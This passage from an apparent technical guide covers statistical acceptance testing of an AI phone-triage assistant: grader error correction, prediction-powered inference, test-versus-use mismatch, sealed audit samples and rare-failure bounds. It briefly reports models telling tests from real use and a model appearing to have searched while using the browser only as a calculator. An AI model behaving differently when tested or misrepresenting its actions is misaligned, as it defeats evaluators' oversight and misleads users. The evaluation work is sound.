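The correction that takes the least work is to have people check every flagged response. This removes the false alarms, so the tester only has to allow for failures that the grader missed. If the grader caught 45 of 50 failures, the exact method gives a lower bound of 78% on the TPR at 97.5% confidence. An assistant that fails 1% of the time should then have at least 0.78% of its responses flagged and confirmed. Testing against that figure at an error level of 2.5% keeps the total risk of false acceptance within 5%, and allows about 60 confirmed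 failures in 10,000 responses.

| Method | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0% | At 0.2% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected test, 500 acceptable and 50 failing labels | 34% | 23% | 11% |
| Corrected test, 5,000 acceptable and 50 failing labels | 97% | 87% | 52% |
| Corrected test, grader's error rates known exactly | 100% | More than 99% | 86% |
| People grade 550 random responses, no machine grades | 100% | 70% | 24% |
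| People check every flag, 50 failing labels | 100% | More than 99% | 96% |

At a true rate of 0.5%, people would check about 244 flagged responses, so with the 50 labelled failures this method takes fewer than 300 human labels. The checkers should also receive some unflagged responses, without being told which responses were flagged, so that the flags do not influence them.

The 50 failures are hard to find. If the assistant fails 1% of the time, people would have to grade about 5,000 random responses to find them. The tester would probably collect failures from older versions or write them by hand instead, and the grader may not catch those at the same rate as it catches the current version's mistakes.

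### Human labels alone or prediction-powered inference

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected test has more power than the human labels alone, assuming a very large machine-graded sample and a calibration set drawn at random:

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

For the grader in the example, the left side is 0.77. If the limit is 25% and the true failure rate is 15%, the right side is 0.40, so machine grading helps. If the limit is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, the right side is 4.2, so the human labels alone are better. Machine grading would help in the second case only if the grader's FPR were below about 0.22%.

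In prediction-powered inference (PPI), people instead grade a random sample of responses that the grading model has also graded, and the tester uses the difference between the two failure rates to correct the model's rate on the large set. Suppose the model flags 14 of 550 sampled responses, people find three failures among them, and the model flags 2.4% of the large set. The model overstated the failure rate in the sample by 2 percentage points (11 in 550), so the corrected estimate for the large set is about 0.4%.

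This differs from the approach in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which estimates the grader's two error rates and solves for the true rate, as R = (R_J − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI gives a less variable estimate than this formula in large samples. A refinement called PPI++ gives the machine grades a weight, λ, according to how informative they are:

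estimate = human rate + λ × (machine rate on the large set − machine rate on the human-graded sample)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the machine grades, and setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. For pass/fail grades, Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise in large samples as any method can be without further assumptions.

In experiments by Feng and colleagues, PPI usually had more power than the corrected test, especially with poor graders, but it did not beat the oracle. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a case on the R-Judge benchmark in which the machine grades were off by about 13 percentage points. Variants of PPI corrected this error and gave intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone.

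The gain depends on the squared correlation between machine and human grades. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that PPI is worthwhile at 0.4 or above, and that a grader below 0.2 is too poor to use. At a true failure rate of 15%, the grader in the example has a squared correlation of 0.77, and PPI++ with 550 human labels would nearly halve the width of the interval. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the same grader's squared correlation is only 0.16, because about four-fifths of the failures it flags are false alarms. PPI++ would then narrow the interval by about 8%, and ordinary PPI would make it about twice as wide as it would be with human labels alone.

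Even the 8% is doubtful, because 550 random responses would contain about three failures, too few to choose λ well or to rely on the usual normal approximation. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but at a 1% failure rate a sample of 15 would usually contain no failures. For a limit this low, it is safer to base the verdict on an exact test of human grades and to use machine grades to find responses for people to check.

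Another option is to restrict the grader's error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that range from the human labels. One version of the method, which groups responses by the grader's confidence, cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were few. Because the lower error comes with some bias, the method suits monitoring better than a pass/fail verdict that has to limit false acceptance.

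### When the grader's error rates change

The corrected threshold is valid only if the grader's error rates are the same in the test as in the calibration. Suppose the tester calibrated the grader on 5,000 acceptable responses from an older version of the assistant and found an FPR of 2%. The new version writes more clearly, and the FPR falls to 1%. An assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time would now have 1.89% of its responses flagged, well below the critical value of 2.45%. It would pass about 99% of the time, although the test was designed to pass it at most 5% of the time.

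*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the resulting bias is proportional to 1/J, where J is the TPR minus the FPR. A change of one percentage point in the FPR shifts the estimated failure rate by about 1.1 points when J is 0.88, and by about five points when J is 0.2.

Fiedler also measured how much J changes between models, using two graders on answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In mathematics, J for the grader Gemma 4 31B was similar for the two models, at 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, J was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. In one case, reusing one calibration for both models made the more accurate model look less accurate, with high apparent confidence.

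The tester should therefore calibrate on responses from the frozen configuration under test, which PPI normally requires anyway. The sensitivity correction allows the tester to reuse old labels, but checking whether reuse is safe requires new ones, which removes much of the saving in labelling.

### When graders share blind spots

A grader can also miss the errors the tested model makes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a GPT-based grader may give high scores to clinical text from a GPT model because neither recognises the error. Choosing a grader from another developer may not solve this. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 was much worse at grading Gemma 3 than Qwen, but so was Mistral Large, which comes from a different developer.

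Adding graders helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders. The ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders by the design-effect formula in the previous section. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different providers.

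*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine graders, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even using a different type of grader may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another type of grader, called decision models, and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

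The correction remains valid despite a shared blind spot if people label a representative set of the assistant's own failures, because the grader's measured TPR will then be low. A calibration set of obvious failures would overstate the TPR. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures that testers wrote but only 45% of the assistant's real ones. In the version of the test where people check every flag, an assistant that misdirects 1.3% of chest-pain callers would have about 58 confirmed failures and would pass more often than not against an allowance of 60.

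To detect this, people have to grade some responses that the grading model did not flag. If the assistant fails 1.3% of the time and the grader misses 55% of those failures, a random sample of 550 unflagged responses would contain about four failures. If the grader really caught 90%, the same sample would probably contain one or none.

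## Matching the test to the conditions of use

An upper confidence bound applies only to the population that the tester sampled. If the test calls differ from the calls that real people make to the hospital, a bound that is correct for the test calls can be far too low for the real ones. More trials of the same kind do not fix this, because they only make the estimate for the test calls more precise.

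Kaur gives the counterexample of a system that fails on only one kind of input, which is almost absent from the test but accounts for nearly all real use. The system will probably pass without failures and then fail nearly every user. Without an assumption that links the test to real use, a test with no failures therefore places no limit on the failure rate in use.

The hospital could easily have a milder version of this problem. Suppose the testers record their calls in a quiet office, and the assistant misdirects everyone who rings from a busy street. After 913 test calls without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.33%. If 30% of real callers with chest pain ring from a busy street, the failure rate in use is about 30%.

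One workable assumption is that each kind of call fails equally often in the test and in use, so that only the mixture differs. In that case, as deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proves, the two failure rates can differ by no more than:

D × (p_max − p_min)

Here p_max and p_min are the failure rates for the worst and best kinds of call, and D is the share of calls that would have to change kind for the test mixture to match the real one. If D is 10% and the failure rates range from 0.2% to 5%, the overall failure rates in the test and in use differ by at most 0.48 percentage points. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.6% on the test mixture could then fail on up to 1.08% of calls in use, just above the hospital's limit.

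### Benchmarks and real requests

Kaur compared real queries with AdvBench and HarmBench, two public safety benchmarks made up of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The 9,089 real queries came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by meaning, but between benchmark prompts and real queries it was about 0.06 on both measures. The benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as from the real queries, so a tester could not use one to check whether the other represents real use.

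Kaur points out that this comparison covers only ordinary traffic. Real use also includes attempted misuse and deliberate attacks, and designers of attack benchmarks intend them to differ from everyday conversation. AdvBench might represent real attacks well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check it against. Requirement A concerns ordinary callers, so a set of hostile prompts would be a poor test of it, however many prompts the set contained.

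If a test covers the right kinds of situation in the wrong proportions, the tester can correct the result by weighting each kind by its share of real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates the need for this weighting. Models refused sexual and violent requests at similar rates on a benchmark, but users would encounter harmful sexual content about ten times as often as harmful violent content because they ask for it more.

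Suppose the triage assistant's failure rate is 0.4% on clear phone lines and 4% on noisy ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give an average of 2.2%. If 10% of real chest-pain calls come over noisy lines, the failure rate in use is 0.76% (0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 4%), which is within the hospital's limit. If 20% do, it is 1.12%, which is above it. The verdict therefore depends on the share of chest-pain calls that come over noisy lines, which cannot be measured by testing the model.

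The AI Act requires providers to consider such facts. Under *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, test data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose and must reflect the people and setting in which it will operate. The article does not explain how to demonstrate this. Benchmark developers also seem to have no agreed method. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality* and found a lack of clarity about how to make results carry over to real use. Five interviews cannot represent the whole field, but the finding is consistent with the gap that Kaur measured.

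### The conformance claim

One remedy, proposed by deVadoss, is for the provider to file a conformance claim that declares a mixture of uses and states that a particular system fails less often than a set limit under that mixture. The table shows what the claim contains and how the hospital could complete it for requirement A.

| Item | What the provider declares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The frozen configuration, including memory and resource limits | The version that the outside body tested |
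| Declared mixture | The share of each kind of situation in use | 80% clear lines, 20% noisy lines |
| Threshold | The tolerated failure rate | 1% |
| Certification error level | The highest permitted chance of false acceptance in the test | 5% |
| Monitoring error level | The error level of a statistical check that runs during use | 5% |
| Horizon | How many uses the claim covers before it expires | 2,000 chest-pain calls, or about a year |
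| Fallback | What replaces the system if the claim lapses | Nurses answer the calls |

The formal definition also includes a class of permitted policies. The claim lapses if monitoring raises an alarm, the configuration changes or the horizon ends. deVadoss's results on retests and the cost of the fallback belong in a later section on those events.

The declared mixture is the most useful addition to an ordinary certificate. A hospital in another town could compare the mixture with its own call records to see whether the test result applies there. If 40% of its callers had noisy lines, it would know it needed a new test. The AI Act already requires part of this information (European Commission, *Article 13*). A provider's instructions must state the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, but they do not have to list the share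 of each kind of use.

### How a provider gains from an easy mixture

A provider that chooses its own mixture can make the test easier without improving the system. Suppose 20% of the hospital's chest-pain calls really come over noisy lines, so the assistant's failure rate in use is 1.12%. The outside body draws its 913 test calls from the declared mixture and allows four failures.

| Declared share of noisy calls | Failure rate under that mixture | Chance of passing |
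|---|---|---|
| 20% (the truth) | 1.12% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.76% | 18% |
| 0% | 0.40% | 70% |

The test is sound in every row because it limits the risk of false acceptance for the mixture that the provider declared, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would find no error.

To discourage false declarations, deVadoss proposes a penalty based on a scoring rule, a formula for comparing forecasts with outcomes. After release, an enforcement body observes the real traffic and scores each use. For every kind of situation, it subtracts the declared share from 1 if that kind occurred and from 0 if it did not, then squares the differences and adds them up. The provider's penalty is the average score multiplied by a weight, λ.

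This rule is strictly proper, which means that only the true mixture gives the lowest expected score. In the example, an honest declaration scores 0.32 on average, declaring 10% noisy calls scores 0.34, and declaring none scores 0.40. If λ is ten times the value of the certificate, leaving out the noisy calls adds 0.8 of that value to the provider's expected penalty. It raises the chance of passing by about 0.67, a gain worth less than the added penalty.

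The provider still gains from a small lie. If it declares 18% noisy calls instead of 20%, its chance of passing rises by 0.013, while the extra penalty is only 0.008 of the certificate's value. The benefit of a small lie grows in proportion to its size, but the penalty grows with its square. deVadoss shows that, for this reason, in general no finite penalty makes complete honesty the provider's best choice.

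The penalty does limit how much a false declaration can hide. If C is the number of kinds of situation and V is the value of the certificate, the failure rate in use can exceed the rate under the declared mixture by at most:

½ × (p_max − p_min) × √(C × V/λ)

Quadrupling the penalty weight halves this limit. A regulator can therefore choose λ according to how much hidden failure it will accept.

deVadoss simulated 500 deployments to see how the penalty might work. Each had eight kinds of situation, with failure rates between 1% and 12%. The simulation applied the 400-trial test described earlier to each deployment, with a tolerated failure rate of 5% and at most 11 failures allowed for a pass. The true failure rate was above 5% in 421 deployments, so any pass among them was unsupported. The table gives the penalty weight as a multiple of the certificate's value.

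| Penalty weight | Deployments where honesty was the best choice | Chance of an unsupported pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.457 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.342 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.150 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.012 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.002 |

At a weight of 10, some providers still did best by slightly distorting their declarations, but the chance of an unsupported pass was about the same as if all of them had been honest. Making every provider completely honest would have required a much higher weight, since one deployment needed 939.

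All of deVadoss's evidence comes from simulations that involved no language model, working product or human provider, and that deVadoss designed after drafting the mathematical results. The simulations therefore show how large the effects are under chosen assumptions, but they do not show that a real penalty would work.

Several of the assumptions would be hard to meet. Someone other than the provider has to see the real traffic, and deVadoss suggests app stores and cloud platforms, which would give those companies considerable power as private regulators. The parties also have to agree on how to divide situations into kinds. A provider that listed all "noisy lines" as one kind could test only calls with mild crackle and omit those in which half the words are missing, without misstating any kind's share of the traffic.

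An honest provider may also guess wrong. A hospital opening its first telephone line does not know who will ring, and a fast, patient assistant could attract callers who would never have waited for a nurse. The hospital would then face the penalty for a change it did not foresee. For a new service, it would be fairer to allow a short period of supervised use before the declaration becomes binding.

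### Small groups within a passing average

Even with a correct mixture, a test can miss a group that the system serves badly. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system fails 15% of the time for 1% of its users and 2% of the time for everyone else. The small group's failure rate is three times the tolerated 5%, but the overall rate is 2.13%, and the system passes the 400-trial test 85% of the time.

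A larger test of the same kind makes a pass more likely. With 1,600 trials the system passes almost every time, because its overall failure rate is below 5% and the test measures that rate more precisely. On average only four of the 400 trials come from the small group, and success in all four would still be compatible with a 50% failure rate in that group.

A tester needs 312 trials from the group to guarantee the tolerated rate for the group itself and give an acceptable system an 80% chance of passing. If the tester samples groups in proportion to their share of users, collecting those 312 trials takes about 31,200 trials in total for a group that makes up 1% of users, and about 3,120 for one that makes up 10%.

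Real data sets are often far too small to detect gaps between groups reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of fairness in clinical risk models, calculates that 8,000 patients per group would give a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap. None of the 78 groups in its benchmark was that large. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

The tester should choose the groups before the test, because a provider that could choose them afterwards would pick those with good results. Each extra group also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck, so every group needs a larger sample, as in the 50-group example by Priye and colleagues.

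If the hospital cannot afford separate tests, it should state that its result applies only to callers as a whole. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for use to include performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which leaves providers some room to omit it. Even a guarantee for each group would not ensure that individuals are treated consistently, as a later section discusses.

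### Stratified sampling and its cost

Stratified sampling, in which the tester divides the calls into groups (strata) and decides how many to draw from each, can reduce the number of trials. A hospital that can identify members of the small group in advance could run 400 general trials and 312 from the group, 712 in all, instead of 31,200. If the tester can find group members only by going through random calls, the search still takes 31,200 calls, but the graders need to grade only the calls that matter.

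When the aim is to measure the overall failure rate, the tester weights each stratum's result by its share of real use. The most precise division of a fixed number of trials is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes as sampling each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. For pass/fail results, this gives:

n_h ∝ W_h × √[p_h(1 − p_h)]

Here n_h is the number of trials in stratum h, W_h is its share of use and p_h is its failure rate. In the example with 20% noisy calls, the formula assigns 44% of the trials to noisy lines. This makes the variance of the estimate 27% lower than with simple random sampling. Drawing from each stratum in proportion to its share of use would reduce the variance by only 2%.

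*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports smaller gains in experiments. Compared with uniform sampling, equal or proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error by about 9%, and approximate Neyman allocation reduced it by about 16%. Neyman allocation requires the tester to estimate the failure rates in advance, and poor estimates reduce the benefit.

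Neyman allocation gives small groups little protection. In the simulation where 1% of users face a 15% failure rate, it would assign them only about ten of 400 trials, because their results barely affect the average. The exact binomial plan also does not apply to a weighted average of several strata. For an acceptance test, the hospital would do better to draw one random sample for the overall verdict and a separate sample for each group it wants to protect.

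Under the hospital's plan, each separate sample for requirement A would need 913 calls. A group that makes up 1% of chest-pain callers produces about 20 chest-pain calls a year, so collecting a sample from real traffic would take over 45 years. The tester would have to write calls or hire actors instead, and then show that those calls resemble the real ones.

### Trials drawn from real traffic

The most direct way to match the test to real use is to sample real calls after the assistant has handled them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

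In deVadoss's version, which uses a sealed sample, the audit works as follows:

1. Before the period begins, the auditor selects the positions of the calls to grade at random, such as the 17th and the 402nd.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. This works like a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the list yet and the auditor can no longer change it.
3. The assistant handles all calls in the normal way.
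4. Independent graders assess the selected calls, and the auditor reveals the list.

Every real call has the same chance of selection, and the assistant cannot tell which calls the graders will see. The sample failure rate is therefore an unbiased estimate of the failure rate across all calls in the period, meaning that its expected value equals that rate. The tester can apply the usual exact bound without knowing the true mix of calls, because random selection reproduces that mix on average.

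The commitment also protects the provider and the public from a dishonest auditor, who could otherwise choose a convenient set of calls after seeing the results. A regulator can use the same sample to assess the evaluator who certified the system before release. If the evaluator predicted a failure rate of 0.5% and the sealed sample shows 3%, the regulator has a reason to doubt that evaluator's next certificate.

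For requirement A, the difficult step is finding the relevant calls. Only 2% of the hospital's calls concern chest pain, so finding 913 of them would mean searching about 45,650 calls, or five and a half months of traffic. The tester cannot rely on the assistant's own records for this search, because they would omit any call in which the assistant failed to notice that the caller had described chest pain, and those calls should count as failures.

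### Using real conversations before release

A sealed sample requires a system already in use, but the hospital wants evidence before exposing any callers to the assistant. One compromise is to replay old conversations through the new system. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut each conversation after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply and used another model to grade it.

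Across 60 comparisons (20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases), the forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the rates in actual use. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed.

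The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The method predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live product, not to changes in what users asked. Testing with real prompts is therefore not enough if the rest of the test environment is unrealistic.

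These forecasts are useful for finding problems but too imprecise to decide whether a model passes when its failure rate is near the limit. If the hospital forecast a failure rate of 0.5%, the true rate would be 1% if the forecast were too low by a factor of two, and 2.5% if it were too low by a factor of five. Replaying a call also keeps everything the caller said up to that point unchanged, although callers might have answered the new assistant differently.

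The hospital could first test the assistant on the openings of recorded calls to its nurses, then run a supervised pilot. Nurses would listen to every call and take over if the assistant had not transferred a caller with chest pain within two minutes. The tester would count each of these takeovers as a failure. The pilot would save no nursing time, but it would provide 913 real chest-pain calls in under six months without making any caller rely on an unproven system.

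Even then, the result would apply only to callers from those months. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates within one release was larger than the median change between successive releases, although changes to the system's instructions contributed to this. A hospital that ran its pilot in summer would have little evidence about winter, when more callers have coughs and chest infections.

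### Privacy and independent grading

When the hospital samples real calls, strangers may hear people describe their symptoms, so it has to restrict access and remove names before grading. Requiring consent can also make the sample less representative. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and they excluded temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attachments, so their forecasts best describe the remaining traffic. If the hospital graded only calls from people who agreed to be recorded, it could miss those too ill or frightened to answer the consent question.

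Tests for separate groups need even more sensitive information, such as a caller's ethnicity or disability. In the EU, *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) now allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data exceptionally, and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Article 72* (European Commission) also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, except for sensitive operational data held by police forces that use it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should plan this monitoring.

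An outside evaluator may have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations that users donated in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. An evaluator could use such a collection to find likely problems in a general chatbot, but it would contain few calls like those to a hospital.

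Independent grading matters as much as access. A provider that decides which sampled calls count as failures can undo the protection of a sealed sample, and deVadoss acknowledges that no statistical method can prevent this. For requirement A, the outside body should therefore receive the recordings directly from the telephone system, choose and pay the graders itself, and prevent the hospital and the vendor from removing any calls before grading.

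## Rare and severe failures

The hospital can check requirement A with 913 test calls because it tolerates a failure rate of 1%. Some failures are too serious for a 1% limit. Suppose the board decides that the assistant may recommend a fatal dose of a painkiller no more than once in ten years. With 100,000 calls a year, the tolerated failure rate is one in a million.

To show this at 95% confidence, the outside body would need about three million test calls without a failure, as many as the line takes in 30 years. At the prices assumed earlier ($12 to write a call and $1 to run and grade it), the test would cost $39 million.

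### How much a clean result tells the tester

Kaur measures the value of a test result by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unacceptable divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. For n independent trials without a failure, the ratio is:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Here p_u is the failure rate of an unacceptable system and p_s that of an acceptable one. Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u. A ratio of 1 means the result gives no evidence about whether the tested system is acceptable or unacceptable.

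Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is 0.07 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate, and the probability of that rate falls only to 44%.

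A single failure can be more informative than no failures, but only when failures are rare. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally informative when the worse model's failure rate, p_u, is about 0.13%. When p_u is 1%, a single failure is evidence that the tested model is the better one, because the worse model would average about five failures and the better one between two and three.

The tester can choose the required ratio, τ, from the costs of the two errors:

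τ = 1/(L × O₀)

L is the loss from accepting an unsafe system divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one, and O₀ is the odds before the test that the system is unsafe. If a false acceptance is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the odds are even, τ is 0.01. A clean test then needs 915 trials at a p_u of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. At the hospital's limit of one in a million, it needs about 9.2 million.

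It is hard to justify a figure for how many times worse a false acceptance is than a delay, but the sample size depends only on the logarithm of that figure. If the hospital considered a false acceptance 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the required number of trials would only double.

Solving for the failure rate gives the lowest p_u at which a budget of N trials can meet the standard, where r is p_s divided by p_u:

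p_min ≈ −ln(τ)/[N × (1 − r)]

With 100,000 trials, this is about one in 72,000 at a τ of 0.5, which is a very weak standard, and about one in 11,000 at a τ of 0.01. Kaur concludes that for rarer failures the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

The boundary depends on how many trials a tester can pay for, so it will fall as testing gets cheaper, but running ten times as many trials lowers it only tenfold. OpenAI's replay of about 1.3 million conversations, described in the previous section, was far larger than Kaur's budget allows. Even if a test of that size found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.3 in a million, more than twice the hospital's limit.

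### Eight public test suites

The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model produces no failures. If the tester passes every model that produces none, this is the chance of falsely accepting a model that is worse than the limit.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
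| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight public suites, including XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and SafetyBench (2,100). Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep false acceptance below 5% for a model that fails 1% of the time. None has the roughly 3,000 needed for a model that fails 0.1% of the time.

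Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper bound for one. If an old model fails 1% of the time and a new one fails 0.5% of the time, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit assesses the size of the suites, not their quality. Kaur applied the same assumed failure rates to every suite, although XSTest's safe prompts measure needless refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

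### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they had to meet aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot show that software is this reliable. To show it with 95% confidence, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years.

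A failure-free service record gives only limited assurance of future reliability. If a tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the probability that a system with t failure-free hours will run another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). A telephone line that has run for one year without failure therefore has an even chance of running for a second. The hospital would need a failure-free record of 990 years to be 99% sure that the next ten would also be failure-free.

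Butler and Finelli also examined the popular remedy of running several separately written programs and letting them outvote a faulty one. If each program fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together far less often. But engineers cannot assume independence, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as the original problem.

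Machine learning makes the task harder still. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a method that divides the possible inputs into small cells and combines the failure rate in each cell with how often such inputs occur. The paper lists two remaining difficulties: estimating from sparse data how often each kind of input occurs, and choosing which of a vast number of cells to test. The method also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, an assumption the paper describes as hard to justify.

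### RoMA and gRoMA

One way around the shortage of failures is to measure how close the system comes to failing. Levy and Perl rely on two tools that do this, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) and its extension gRoMA. Both work on classifiers, which assign a confidence score to each possible label. For a single input, RoMA has four steps:

1. It makes many small random changes to the input, within a set limit.
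2. For each changed input, it records the highest score that the classifier gives to a wrong label.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, it transforms the scale and tests again.
4. It uses the fitted normal curve to calculate how often the score would cross the threshold for a failure.

gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error of an average, to bound the failure rate for the whole category. It includes only inputs that the classifier originally got right, so the result leaves out mistakes that occur without any disturbance.

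The published validation of RoMA provides little evidence of its accuracy on rare failures. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact but very slow method on small networks. The exact method finished on six of them, where between 10.6% and 95.4% of changed inputs caused a failure, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact results. An error of one percentage point is minor at those rates, but it is ten million times the aviation limit of one in a billion. The exact method ran out of time on all five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, so the accuracy of RoMA's estimates for them is unknown.

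Levy and colleagues also tried RoMA on two versions of a small language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of 1,821 sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after the transformation. RoMA still estimated 94.44% and 93.94% correct, close to the true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. However, these are again failure rates of about 6%.

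If the normality test fails, Levy and Perl suggest redefining the disturbances until the scores are normally distributed, for example by testing similar words instead of typing errors. They require the certificate to state what it leaves out. This is honest, but the certificate in this example would not cover typing errors, which people will still make.

Passing the normality test is not enough either. A one-in-a-billion failure on a normal curve is about six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of 1,000 scores usually contains only one or two beyond three. The sample therefore shows mainly the middle of the distribution, and the tail estimate depends on assuming that the normal curve still fits further out. For example, a sample of 1,000 from Student's t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same spread, is hard to tell from a normal one, yet that distribution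 has about 1,800 times as much probability beyond six standard deviations.

### The aviation target in numbers

For their car-braking example, which borrows the aviation limit, Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance. They do not give the result. At 99% confidence, the exact zero-failure formula requires about 4.6 billion clean trials for a rate of one in a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound after n clean trials of:

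√[ln(1/α)/(2n)]

Setting this to one in a billion with α = 0.01 requires about 2.3 × 10^18 trials. A computer that processed a billion images a second would need 73 years to run them.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many calls because it allows for the largest possible variation in the results, while pass/fail results vary little when failures are rare. Even for requirement A, it requires 14,979 clean calls, compared with 299 under the exact formula. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

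The aviation limit and gRoMA also use different units. The limit applies to an hour of operation, while gRoMA measures failures per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. Levy and Perl call the braking example a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate from a real braking system. Their proposed two-stage structure can still work with an ordinary binomial test and a limit that a tester can feasibly check.

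### Estimating rare outputs by importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester deliberately makes failures more common, then weights each one to correct for this. If the tester draws an input 1,000 times as often as it occurs in normal use, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating how often random text makes a model choose a particular next word or word fragment. The tests used three tiny models and outputs with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, but limited each method to about 65,000 model runs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. A simple method that fitted a normal curve and read off its tail, much as RoMA does, was barely better than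 guessing the same number every time.

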